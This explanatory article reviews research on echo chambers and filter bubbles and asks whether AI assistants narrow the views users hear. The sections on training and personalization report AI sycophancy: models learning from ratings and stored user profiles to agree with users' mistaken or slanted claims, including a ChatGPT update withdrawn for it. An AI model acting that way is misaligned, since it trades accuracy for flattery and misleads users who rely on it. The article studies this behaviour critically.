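# Echo chambers and feedback loops in AI-generated answers

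## How an AI answer can narrow what people hear

An echo chamber is a setting where people hear mostly views they already hold. Researchers developed the idea in studies of partisan broadcasting and social media, and they now ask whether it applies to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which answer questions in conversation. Each assistant runs on a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million monthly users, and Timoneda notes in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) that many of these people go to an assistant for political information.

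### Echo chambers, filter bubbles and selective exposure

Concern about echo chambers predates AI assistants. In *Republic.com*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) described a "Daily Me", a newspaper that each reader assembles alone and whose opinion pages contain nothing the reader disputes. He attributed the problem to people's own choices. In a 2017 interview republished by Harvard Law School, he said that many people enjoy reading what confirms their opinions, and that freedom of choice lets them sort themselves into "echo chambers or information cocoons". He was most concerned about group polarisation, in which people who listen mainly to people like themselves tend to become more extreme and more confident.

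People tend to choose information that supports their beliefs, which psychologists call selective exposure. The meta-analysis *Feeling validated versus being correct* (2009) pooled studies in which people could choose between supporting and challenging information. It found a moderate preference for supporting information, about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.36). The preference was weaker when people held the belief with little conviction, and it reversed when the challenging information helped them with a current goal.

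The activist Eli Pariser shifted attention from readers to the automatic filters that select what they see. In The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he explained that a filter bubble is the "personal universe of information" these filters build around each person from what that person clicks on. He thought its invisibility was one of its worst features. In a radio interview with WNYC Studios, he described two acquaintances who both searched for "BP" during the company's oil spill. One saw news of the spill and its environmental consequences, while the other saw investment tips.

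A person in an echo chamber hears little disagreement, whatever the reason. A filter bubble is an echo chamber that ranking algorithms create without any active choice by the user. The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a review of the social-science evidence, found both to be rarer than public debate assumes. It also notes that nobody can diagnose an echo chamber from a single platform, because a person with a one-sided Twitter feed may also watch the BBC. By the same reasoning, a one-sided answer from an assistant does not put anyone in an echo chamber if they hear the other side at work or at dinner.

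All of these accounts describe people not hearing certain voices. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018), calls this an epistemic bubble and distinguishes it from an echo chamber. In a bubble, people don't hear relevant voices, perhaps by accident, because their friends share their politics or a filter has removed the rest. In an echo chamber, people may hear outsiders, but insiders have taught them to distrust anyone outside the group. Exposure to a missing argument can end a bubble, because the people inside have no prior reason to dismiss whoever makes it. The same exposure can strengthen an echo chamber. For example, a leader who has predicted that outsiders will call the group deluded gains credibility when they do.

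By Nguyen's definitions, an assistant that gives only one side creates a bubble. To create an echo chamber, it would also have to discredit other sources, for example by telling the user that newspapers and experts who disagree are lying. Nguyen complains that everyday usage ignores this distinction, and much of the writing about assistants ignores it too. He also borrows Wittgenstein's warning about a reader who grows more confident with each identical copy of a newspaper. Someone who asks the same question of three assistants trained on much the same text risks a similar mistake.

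### Where a slant can enter

An answer on, say, immigration passes through several stages before it reaches the user, and each can favour some positions over others.

Developers first train a model to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents, and it learns facts, arguments and habits of phrasing from them. It can more easily reproduce positions that people have written about at length than positions they have written little about. At this stage the model only continues text. Timoneda notes that it may well respond to "What is the capital of France?" with another question, such as what the capital of Germany is. Developers therefore train it further on questions paired with good answers, which requires someone to decide what a good answer is.

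Next, the developer has the model write several answers to the same prompt (four to nine in the procedure Timoneda describes), and people rank them from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), made assistants far more useful and less offensive. It is also the leading explanation for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or consistency.

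The operator, meaning whoever decides how an assistant behaves, also adds rules. It can be the company that trains the assistant, a firm that deploys it under its own instructions, or a state that sets binding rules for it. OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec" and Anthropic a "constitution", and a company writing such a document has to decide which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. Some rules shape the training. Others are in a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives with every conversation, or in filters that block questions or alter answers before the user sees them. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon. Developers disclose only part of this, and Timoneda observes that an outsider who finds a slant therefore usually cannot tell which step produced it.

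Many assistants also search the web before they answer, and the documents they retrieve can slant the result regardless of what the model learned in training. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), the behavioural scientist Oleg Urminsky describes how an early AI version of Microsoft's Bing search engine sometimes rewrote a slanted query before searching. A question about why nuclear energy is dangerous, for example, became one about its risks and benefits. On the topics where Bing did this, the slant in the question no longer affected the result. Urminsky adds that broader retrieval helps only if the added sources are as good as the original ones. It would not help with a question about where Barack Obama was born, because a broader search mostly adds conspiracy sites.

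Assistants can store a user's profile or past conversations and give them to the model with each new question, which can make it more likely to agree when it should not. Researchers at Meta tested this effect with 3,298 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*). Placing a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user directly before the message raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The rate rose for every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of some other person made little difference, which suggests that the increase came from the profile's content. The study was a stress test with synthetic users, so it does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

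Finally, the wording of a question can narrow the answer even without memory or personalisation. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 768 people what they would type into Google to learn about topics such as caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy. Depending on the topic, between 9 and 34 percent of the search terms leaned one way, and the lean correlated weakly with what the person already believed (r between 0.13 and 0.24). In later experiments they assigned slanted queries at random, so that prior beliefs were the same on average in each group. On gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, people who read ChatGPT's reply to a query that presumed one conclusion ended up with beliefs about half a standard deviation apart from those of people who read its reply to the opposite query. The model was GPT-3.5, now several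 generations old. Together, these results suggest a weak feedback loop in which people's beliefs slightly affect how they word their questions, and the wording has a somewhat larger effect on what they believe afterwards.

### Why training on ratings breeds sycophancy

The simple explanation is that people like agreement, so raters reward it and the model learns to agree. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically when this happens and how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

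In the standard setup the reward model gives every answer a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other. Suppose a user's question contains a mistake, and raters choose the answer that goes along with it over the answer that corrects it 60 percent of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1, and the score gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. Training then reweights the model's answers according to the rule

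new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

where β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers another, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of 1.5 for each unit of β. A model that went along with the mistake 30 percent of the time before training does so 39 percent of the time at β = 1 and about 76 percent at β = 5. The raters' lean never exceeded 60–40. A model that almost never made the error to begin with is much safer: from a starting rate of 1 percent, the same pressure takes it only to about 7.

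The bias that Shapira and colleagues describe matters for echo chambers because it favours whichever side of a dispute the user signals, even implicitly, as in "why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?" Raters can reward agreement with a climate sceptic on one prompt and with a climate activist on the next, and a model trained on both learns to agree with whoever is asking.

Why raters would do this is less certain. They may find an agreeable answer kinder, or they may share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared misconceptions explain much of the bias, it should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as when a user presses a thumbs-up button. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward, and the update proved so sycophantic that the company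 withdrew it. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The episode fits the conjecture but cannot establish it, because several things changed at once.

To test how often real ratings favour agreement over correction, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of factual questions that contained a user's error. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the team then picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Correct answers therefore scored higher more often than not, at least on questions with a checkable answer, which political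 questions often lack.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the human ratings and found a weaker preference for agreement than the simple account suggests. In two widely used collections, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points. In a third, Community Alignment, which drew raters from five countries to study differences in values, the margin was 1.5 points. Much of the preference also came from cases where the user was right and the answer should have agreed. But when users made unsound moral claims, visitors to the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This evidence suggests that sycophancy depends on whom developers ask to rate answers, and how they ask.

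Developers increasingly replace some human raters with AI judges, which can also reward unwarranted agreement. The Meta researchers had a model write a grading guide for "social harmony" without mentioning sycophancy, and the guide rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." They then trained a small model on guides for 20 such values, and on guides for the opposite of each. The rate of unwarranted agreement was 39.9 percent with the first set and 36.9 percent with the second. This difference is modest, and the researchers had chosen the values because they looked likely to cause trouble.

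### One composed answer

Feeds and search pages narrow what people see by choosing which items appear and in what order. Each item is still separate and shows its source, so a reader can notice when they all come from one side. An assistant usually gives one continuous piece of prose instead. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, argue that such an answer contains choices about which perspectives to include and stress, yet reads like an objective response, so a user has little way of knowing what it left out. The answer is also private. Subscribers to a partisan newspaper all get the same front page, which its critics can read too, but nobody else sees the answer an assistant gives to one person.

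The space an answer gives each view matters, as well as whether the view appears at all. In Leung and Urminsky's experiment, the ChatGPT replies acknowledged the opposing view, typically in a sentence or two at the end, but readers' beliefs still moved toward the view that filled most of the reply. When Urminsky described this result on the Chicago Booth Review podcast, the host, Hal Weitzman, compared the closing caveat to the small print on a medicine, and Urminsky agreed.

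An AI answer can also widen what people hear, depending on what the assistant includes. A list of links allows selective exposure, because readers choose which links to open and can skip those they disagree with. A composed answer can put an opposing argument in the middle of a paragraph they have already started reading.

### Four assistants and a hundred people

People tend to use the word "narrowing" for two different things, which an invented example can separate. Suppose that of 100 people, 50 hold position A on some question, 30 hold B and 20 hold C. They all consult the same assistant, which could be one of four kinds. The mirror tells each person their own view. The uniform assistant tells everyone A. The steered assistant tells everyone C because its operator prefers C. The proportional assistant gives everyone all three positions, devoting half of its answer to A, 30 percent to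 B and 20 percent to C.

Shannon entropy, a standard measure of variety from information theory, quantifies the difference. If each position has a share p of what people hear, the entropy in bits is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the positions. A single view gives 0 bits. The 50/30/20 split gives 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 ≈ 1.49 bits, and three equal shares would give the maximum for three positions, about 1.58.

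| Assistant | Each person hears | Bits per person | All 100 together hear | Bits for the population | People who hear a view other than their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Own view only | 0 | A 50, B 30, C 20 | 1.49 | 0 |
| Uniform | A only | 0 | A only | 0 | 50 |
| Steered | C only | 0 | C only | 0 | 80 |
| Proportional | A, B and C | 1.49 | A 50, B 30, C 20 | 1.49 | 100 |

Across the whole population, the mirror and the proportional assistant give the same 50/30/20 mix of views, but with the mirror, no one hears a view they don't already hold. The total variety in the population equals the average variety each person hears plus the variety between people. With the mirror, all 1.49 bits of variety lie between people, whereas the proportional assistant lets each person hear all of it.

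The uniform assistant eliminates variety across the population, but it is an echo chamber only for the 50 people who already held A. The other 50 hear something they disagree with every time they ask. The steered assistant contradicts 80 people out of 100, so it is far from an echo chamber, yet it may be the most troubling of the four. Entropy gives it the same score as the uniform assistant because entropy depends only on how many views people hear and in what shares, not on which views they are. To tell the two assistants apart, we have to compare the views they give with a reference, such as the opinions of the public or of experts.

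A person who holds view A cannot tell the mirror from the uniform assistant by asking it the question, because both answer A. Telling them apart requires comparing the answers given to several people with different views. The table shows only what people hear from the assistant, not whether they believe it or what they hear from everyone else.

Researchers hold four broad views on how real assistants affect the range of opinion people hear. Some expect little change, because most people already get news and opinion from many places and an assistant only adds one more. Others fear that sycophancy and memory will lead assistants to repeat each user's own beliefs back to them. A third group expects assistants to make people's views more alike, which some of its members welcome as movement toward expert opinion and others regret as a loss of variety. A fourth group worries about operators, who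 could steer millions of conversations toward a position they prefer. The disagreement is partly factual, about whether assistants change their political answers to suit the user, and whether those answers change what people believe and for how long. It is also partly about measurement and judgement, because fair representation requires identifying which positions an answer contains and deciding how much of it each position should get.

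## The view that online echo chambers are rarer than feared

Researchers who expect AI assistants to change little usually have in mind what many people once predicted about online news, and then social media: that readers would see only opinions they already held. When social scientists looked at what people read, they mostly found ordinary news diets and little interest in politics. In *New report: Debunking "echo chamber" hype*, Brendan Nyhan summarised a review that he and three other political scientists wrote for the Knight Foundation. They concluded that highly polarised, uniform news diets "at most capture the experience of a minority of the public".

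Other researchers, also with good data, report echo chambers on the largest social media platforms. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team measures. Suppose a user named Anna talks on Twitter only to people who vote as she does, but she watches the BBC most evenings and argues with her brother-in-law on Sundays, and her opinions haven't changed in ten years. Three researchers could study her without making a mistake and still reach different conclusions. One who maps her Twitter conversations would find an echo chamber, but one who records everything she reads and hears would not. A third who changes her Twitter feed and surveys her afterwards would probably find her opinions unchanged.

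### What people read across all their media

Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, started with the browsing histories of 1.2 million Americans who had installed a Microsoft toolbar and agreed to share their data from March to May 2013. They kept only people who had read at least ten substantive news articles and two opinion pieces in that period. Only 50,383 people, about 4 percent, had read that much, which itself supports the view that online echo chambers are rarer than feared.

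Flaxman and colleagues scored each news outlet by the estimated share of its readers who had voted Republican in the last presidential election. Among the 20 most popular outlets, scores ran from 0.30 for the BBC to 0.61 for the conservative site Newsmax. A reader's score is the typical score of the outlets they visit. The researchers define segregation as the root-mean-square gap between the scores of two readers picked at random, which equals √2 times the standard deviation of readers' scores. Overall segregation was 0.11, about the gap between the scores of ABC News and Fox News.

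The gap depended on how people reached an article and on whether it was reporting or opinion:

| Route to the article | Gap for reporting | Gap for opinion | Share of reporting read | Share of opinion read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News aggregator | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Outlet's own site | 0.11 | 0.13 | 79% | 67% |
| Social media | 0.12 | 0.17 | 6% | 10% |
| Search engine | 0.12 | 0.20 | 14% | 23% |

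Social media and search engines are associated with larger gaps, as Pariser feared, especially for opinion. A gap of 0.20 is the distance between Fox News and the left-wing site Daily Kos. But opinion pieces made up only 6 percent of the news these people read, and most readers went directly to a familiar outlet's site. Only about 1 in 300 clicks on Facebook links led to substantive news. The data also can't separate the effect of personalised search results from that of readers' own behaviour. Someone who types "obamacare" gets different articles from someone who types "health care reform", and two people who see the same results may click on different ones.

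This study gives little support to the idea that individuals read both sides, although sceptics cite it for its modest overall gap. About 78 percent of these readers got most of their news from a single publication. Among readers who were not centrists, fewer than 5 percent of the partisan articles they read came from the opposing side. People saw more of the other side through search and social media, even though the gaps between readers were largest there. A search engine shows people several outlets where a homepage shows them one, so each person's reading becomes more varied even as the averages move further apart. The typical reader was loyal to one mainstream outlet, so their reading was narrow but rarely extreme.

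In *(Almost) Everything in Moderation*, the political scientist Andrew Guess used records of Americans' browsing from 2015 and 2016 to compare the slant of Democrats' and Republicans' news diets. The two distributions overlapped by about 65 percent in 2015 and about 50 percent in 2016. The drop is large, but two years of data can't establish a trend, especially when one included a presidential election. A small group of committed partisans accounted for a disproportionate share of the traffic to slanted sites, so counting visits makes partisan reading look more widespread than counting people does. Nieman Lab's *Republicans and Democrats read a lot of the same news* (2020) highlighted another of his findings, that most people don't read much about politics.

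Browsing records leave out television, radio and conversation. To include them, Dubois and Blank (2018), in *The echo chamber is overstated*, analysed a Google-funded survey of 2,000 British internet users from January 2017. It asked how often people read something they disagreed with, checked a source they didn't normally use, confirmed political information through a search or an offline source, and found something that changed their opinion. Each person also received a "media diversity" score from 0 to 48, based on how often they used 12 kinds of media for political information. People with more diverse media habits reported each of these experiences more often. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on diversity scored 0.31 to 0.50 standard deviations higher on the survey questions, after allowing for age, education, political interest and other characteristics. The pattern also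 held among people on the political left and right.

Dubois and Blank estimate that about 8 percent of their sample was likely to be in an echo chamber. They inferred this from survey answers, counting the 148 respondents who scored 10 or less on media diversity and said they had no interest in politics, because both traits went with worse answers. Such people may be poorly informed, but they hardly resemble the partisans Sunstein worried about. The survey also relies on respondents' memory, and Dubois and Blank acknowledge that people overestimate how often they see conflicting views. Some of the strong association probably comes from the questions themselves, since people who claim to use many sources will tend to claim to check other sources too.

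Dubois and Blank's case against studies of a single platform is stronger. They write that without a special theoretical reason for such studies, "we should stop doing them." Respondents aged 18 to 34 had accounts on five social media sites on average, so even a huge dataset from one site would leave out most of their online life and everything offline.

### The 2020 Facebook experiment

A single platform can still matter if it is big enough, and Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, Facebook's owner, to measure and then change what American adults saw on the platform. The lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

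A Facebook classifier estimated each user's politics on a scale from liberal to conservative, and the team scored pages and groups by the average politics of their audiences. The median user received 50.4 percent of what they saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7 percent from sources on the other side. The rest came from sources in between. Only 20.6 percent of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources, though the figure rose to 29 percent for political content.

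Both sides can use these numbers. A fifth of users is a minority, but on a platform of that size it comes to more than 45 million people. However, political content made up only about 7 percent of what the median user saw, and news about the same, so much of the "like-minded content" was presumably personal posts, such as a friend's holiday photographs.

The researchers recruited Facebook users through invitations in their feeds and randomly chose half of them for treatment. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the presidential election, Facebook ranked everything from like-minded sources lower in the treated group's feeds. The final sample was 23,377 people. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7 percent of what the control group saw and 36.2 percent of what the treated group saw. Content from the other side rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 percent, because sources with no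 clear leaning filled most of the space.

The team then compared the two groups on eight measures of political attitude, including hostility toward the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, and found no measurable effect on any of them. The estimates were precise enough to rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and none of 272 subgroup tests showed a significant effect. Treated users were slightly more likely than the control group to click on, like or share the like-minded posts they saw.

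This experiment is the best single piece of evidence for the sceptics, because it changed real feeds for three months and could detect small effects. But the average treated user still saw 92 like-minded items a day, against 143 in the control group. If about 7 percent of the missing 51 were political, the experiment removed only three or four like-minded political posts a day. The researchers deliberately reduced non-political like-minded content too, because even a non-political post can signal which side a friend is on. They also concede that Facebook provides only a small part of most people's information.

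For ethical reasons, the researchers also removed like-minded content rather than adding it, although the usual worry is about people seeing more of it. They warn that the two changes may not have equal and opposite effects. If years in a one-sided feed had hardened someone's views, three months in a more mixed one might not soften them. The design could not detect effects that had built up before September 2020, although people who had joined Facebook more recently responded no differently from the rest. The result is therefore strong evidence against the popular remedy of showing people less like-minded content, and somewhat weaker evidence against the claim that one-sided feeds polarize people.

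### Who talks to whom

Research on social networks is less favourable to the sceptics' view. In *The echo chamber effect on social media*, Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2021) analysed more than 100 million posts and interactions by over a million active users of Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab, a lightly moderated platform popular on the right. They estimated each user's political leaning from their posts or likes. On Twitter, for instance, they averaged the political scores of the news outlets a user linked to. They then compared each user's leaning with the average leaning of the user's connections.

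Cinelli and colleagues found that users' leanings closely matched those of their connections in Twitter discussions of abortion and Facebook discussions of vaccines. They also ran a simulation, based on epidemic models, in which one user starts with a piece of information and passes it to each connection with some probability, and recorded who eventually received it. On Facebook and Twitter, the information mostly reached people who shared the first user's leaning. On Reddit and Gab, the starting point made no difference, but only because nearly everyone in the data leaned the same way, left on Reddit and right on Gab. The researchers acknowledge that on those two platforms they may have been looking inside a single echo chamber.

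The study shows that people who are active on divisive topics cluster with others who agree, but it provides much less evidence about what ordinary users read. On Facebook, the researchers treated two people as connected if they had commented on the same post, even if neither had read the other's comment. The data exclude people who only read and never post or like anything. The simulation traces where information could travel through such a network, but the researchers did not check whether real posts followed the same paths or changed anyone's mind.

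Terren and Borge (2021), in *Echo chambers on social media*, reviewed 55 studies. All the studies with clear evidence of echo chambers used digital traces such as follows, likes and retweets, and all those that found none relied on what people said about themselves. Digital traces probably overstate echo chambers because they overrepresent committed people on a single platform, while surveys probably understate them because respondents can describe themselves as more open-minded than they are.

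The Reuters Institute's review for the Royal Society drew on a wider range of research. Like the sceptics, it concluded that echo chambers are rare, and it found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. Where one-sided news diets exist, they seem to result more from people's own choices than from algorithms. The review found very mixed evidence on whether news and media use make people more polarised.

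At least one specialist has since changed their mind. *Unbundling and Abundance* (2025), a Crooked Timber post by an editor of a journal devoted to descriptive research on digital media, defines an echo chamber as a media diet with a high percentage from one side of the political spectrum. Earlier research had consistently found that social media did not fit that definition. The author now writes that "Social media is an echo chamber" and credits large-scale descriptive research for the change. The Facebook data fit this view reasonably well, since the median user saw more than three times as much from like-minded sources as from the other side. But the definition covers only what people see on social media. Someone can accept it and still think that Anna is fine, because she also has BBC news and her brother-in-law.

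### Experiments in which feeds moved opinions

If echo chambers polarise people by hiding the other side, showing them the other side should reduce polarisation. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, with 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them in advance what it would post. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the opposing side.

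The Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale of policy opinions than those who did not, a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations. Democrats moved slightly left, but by too little to distinguish from chance. The paper also gives a much larger estimate, 0.60 points, for Republicans who correctly answered every weekly question about the messages. Only 53 people did so, and the calculation attributes the entire effect of the offer to them, so 0.12 is the safer number.

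This result undermines the idea that exposure to opposing views is a simple remedy for echo chambers. It also shows that a month of tweets can shift political opinions, which sceptics tend to doubt. It fits Nguyen's warning that exposure to outsiders can strengthen an echo chamber, but Bail and colleagues could not identify the cause. The Republicans may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or to hearing from political elites, who are more extreme than ordinary voters.

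A later field experiment on Facebook had a conflicting result. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (2022) reports that two months of exposure to news from opposing outlets reduced people's hostility toward the other party. That experiment used news organisations, whereas Bail and colleagues used mostly politicians and commentators, and it measured feelings about the other party rather than policy opinions. Either difference could explain the conflict. The review also found that most studies link heavier use of digital media to more polarisation, and that the studies able to test causes largely agree. This is compatible with echo chambers being rare, because people may become more hostile on social media when they meet their opponents there, often at their worst.

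Two experiments on X (formerly Twitter) support the idea that a feed's content has effects that can't be measured by counting like-minded sources. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them down for some people and up for others. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The effect is small, but it appeared within ten days. The experiments varied how hostile the posts were, so they don't show what happens when a feed becomes more or less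 one-sided.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved toward conservative positions on several political questions, but those who switched the other way did not move away from them. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after leaving the algorithmic feed. Neither switch changed hostility between the parties.

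This asymmetry weakens the inference from the Facebook experiment. If a feed influences people early, by changing whom they follow, researchers who later remove part of it will find no effect. Gauthier and colleagues studied a different platform and a different change, so their result does not show that this happened on Facebook. Their result is also poor evidence for echo chambers, because a feed that shifts its users in one political direction, whatever they believed before, looks more like the steered assistant in the earlier example than the mirror.

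### From feeds to assistants

Nyhan has since extended the sceptical argument to AI. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that fears about language models and other AI "are likely to outstrip reality". They expect AI to reinforce people's existing media habits more than it transforms them. They also expect that most people will still consume relatively little political news, and that changing public opinion durably and at scale will be difficult.

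The first part of the argument is that people's other sources dilute the effect of any single one. If a tenth of someone's political information comes from Facebook, the 2020 experiment, which cut like-minded content there by 17.5 percentage points, would change the like-minded share of all their political information by less than 2 points. An assistant that someone consults about politics once a month, while also watching television news and talking with family, would matter even less.

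The second part concerns persuasion. People bring long-standing loyalties to political questions, and Nyhan and colleagues suggested, in explaining the Facebook result, that information often has only small and temporary effects on opinion. AI makes arguments easier to produce, but campaigns already had plenty. If persuasion is limited by people's attention and willingness to change their minds, more text will not make much difference.

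This forecast is based on earlier media, and *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* makes exceptions. It predicts larger effects where AI lets groups with few resources monitor people or produce material that they could not have managed before, and where states that control AI development build their preferred narratives into the technology. The sceptics' reassurance therefore applies best to people with many news sources and a choice of assistants.

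Critics can reply that an assistant differs from a feed in ways these studies didn't test. Flaxman and colleagues scored articles by the outlet that published them, and the Facebook team scored posts by the politics of their source. Neither method can measure the slant of an answer that an assistant composes privately for one person, often from many sources. Bail's participants could also see which side a post came from and may have discounted it for that reason, but an assistant's answer has no party label.

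People also use an assistant differently from a Facebook feed. Facebook users scrolled past some 260 items a day, few of them political, while someone who asks an assistant about immigration wants an answer and will probably read it. In experiments by Leung and Urminsky, a single ChatGPT reply to a slanted question left people's beliefs about half a standard deviation apart, several times the largest effect that the Facebook experiment could have missed. But this comparison overstates the assistant's relative influence, because Leung and Urminsky measured beliefs right after people read the reply, and on topics such as gas prices, where few people have firm opinions. Experiments on AI persuasion that follow people for weeks are a fairer test.

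Dubois and Blank's survey suggests another difficulty for the sceptics, whose case depends on people having ways out of an echo chamber. The survey treated checking a claim through a search as one of these. Someone who reads a claim on Facebook, asks an assistant whether it is true and then asks the same assistant for the other side has checked twice but consulted only one source. The dilution argument still holds if assistants mostly add to what people already read and watch, but it weakens as people use them in place of the search results, newspapers and reference works they used to check against.

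## The view that assistants return each user's own beliefs

The sceptics' reassurance depends on people having several sources. Researchers who worry about assistants reply that one assistant can answer each person differently, so an echo chamber no longer needs other members. They fear that each user will privately hear their own view back, as in the earlier example of the mirror. Shomik Jain, quoted by Zewe in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, warns that people who talk to a model for a long time and start to outsource their thinking to it may end up in "an echo chamber that you can't escape".

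This could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose Anna half believes that immigration lowers wages, and she asks an assistant why it does. The assistant explains how it can, adds a one-sentence caveat, and offers to discuss the effect on low-paid workers, which Anna accepts. The assistant saves a note that she is worried about immigration and wages, and when she asks about rents the following week, the model receives the note along with her question. Everything Anna has read may be true, but she has heard mostly one side of the argument and may well be surer of her belief than before.

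In this cycle, a user's belief affects how they word a question, the wording affects the answer, the answer prompts a follow-up in the same direction, and the assistant's memory carries the result into the next conversation. There is evidence for every step, but it is much stronger for some than for others.

### From belief to question to answer

People tend to word their questions in ways that favor what they already believe, usually without meaning to. The largest body of evidence is from Leung and Urminsky, who ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants. The link between belief and wording was weak when the researchers chose the topic, but stronger (r = 0.34) when 713 people each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 percent said they had worded their search to confirm what they believed, and excluding these people barely changed the correlation.

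The same tendency appears outside experiments. In the weeks after the 2020 American election, Google users in states that voted more Republican searched more for "Trump won" or "Trump win" relative to the same phrases about Biden (r = 0.53 across states). *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of real health conversations with chatbots, found that people seeking treatment advice often asked leading questions, such as whether a particular drug would work for their condition, instead of asking which drug would be best.

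An early study tested the most direct case, in which the user simply states an opinion. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave each of five chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets about climate change, feminism, abortion and atheism. Annotators marked every reply as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. On average the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios from 1.63 for ChatGPT to 6.22 for Llama.

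Nehring and colleagues argued that chatbots agree with users because a sentence in most text agrees with the one before it, so a program that predicts the next sentence will tend to agree too. They didn't attribute the agreement to human ratings. But the chatbots agreed more readily with statements in favour of these causes than with statements against them, which they would not have done if they only returned each user's beliefs. The study is now mostly of historical interest because the ChatGPT model it tested was GPT-3.5 and two of the other chatbots were already old and small at the time.

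Small changes in wording can also matter. Earlier research summarised in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that models deferred far more often to an opinion stated in the first person ("I think the answer is X") than to one stated in the third person.

### The founding experiment

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) was the first study to test this view with people doing their own searches. The 115 American participants each researched a disputed policy (universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities, or student debt relief) and wrote a short essay about it. They first rated their attitude to the policy on a six-point scale with no neutral option. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them a conventional search engine, a chat assistant built on GPT-4, or the same assistant with links to its sources. All three systems drew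 on the same 47 documents about each topic (18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral), and the assistant had instructions to stay neutral.

Each participant had to make at least three queries. Coders who did not know which system a person had used marked each query as consistent with that person's view, inconsistent with it, neutral, or not a query. The score for biased querying is the percentage of consistent queries minus the percentage of inconsistent ones. Someone who makes three consistent queries and two inconsistent ones scores 60 − 40 = 20.

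The average score was 1.5 with web search, 15.0 with chat and 16.2 with chat plus references. The two chat groups scored 0.76 and 0.60 standard deviations above the web group, which are medium to large effects. But people in the chat groups made only about three and a half queries each, so a score of 15 means only about half a query more for their own side than for the other.

People write whole sentences to a chatbot, and these can include their opinions. One participant called American college "disgusting overpriced and greedy" before asking about debt forgiveness. A keyword search such as "student debt forgiveness" would have hidden that opinion, so some of the difference may be in what people reveal. Web searchers also clicked on more articles that supported their view (4.5 on average) than articles that opposed it (3.3).

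The biased questions had no measurable effect on attitudes, which shifted by an average of less than a tenth of a point in all three groups. The essays leaned toward the writer's original view by about 35 percentage points, whichever system the writer had used. The groups differed when participants read two new articles, one from each side. On a five-point scale, web searchers agreed 0.8 points more with the article on their own side than with the other, while the gap in the chat groups was 1.8 to 1.9 points. Still, a neutral assistant with balanced documents seems to have offset most of the slant in the questions.

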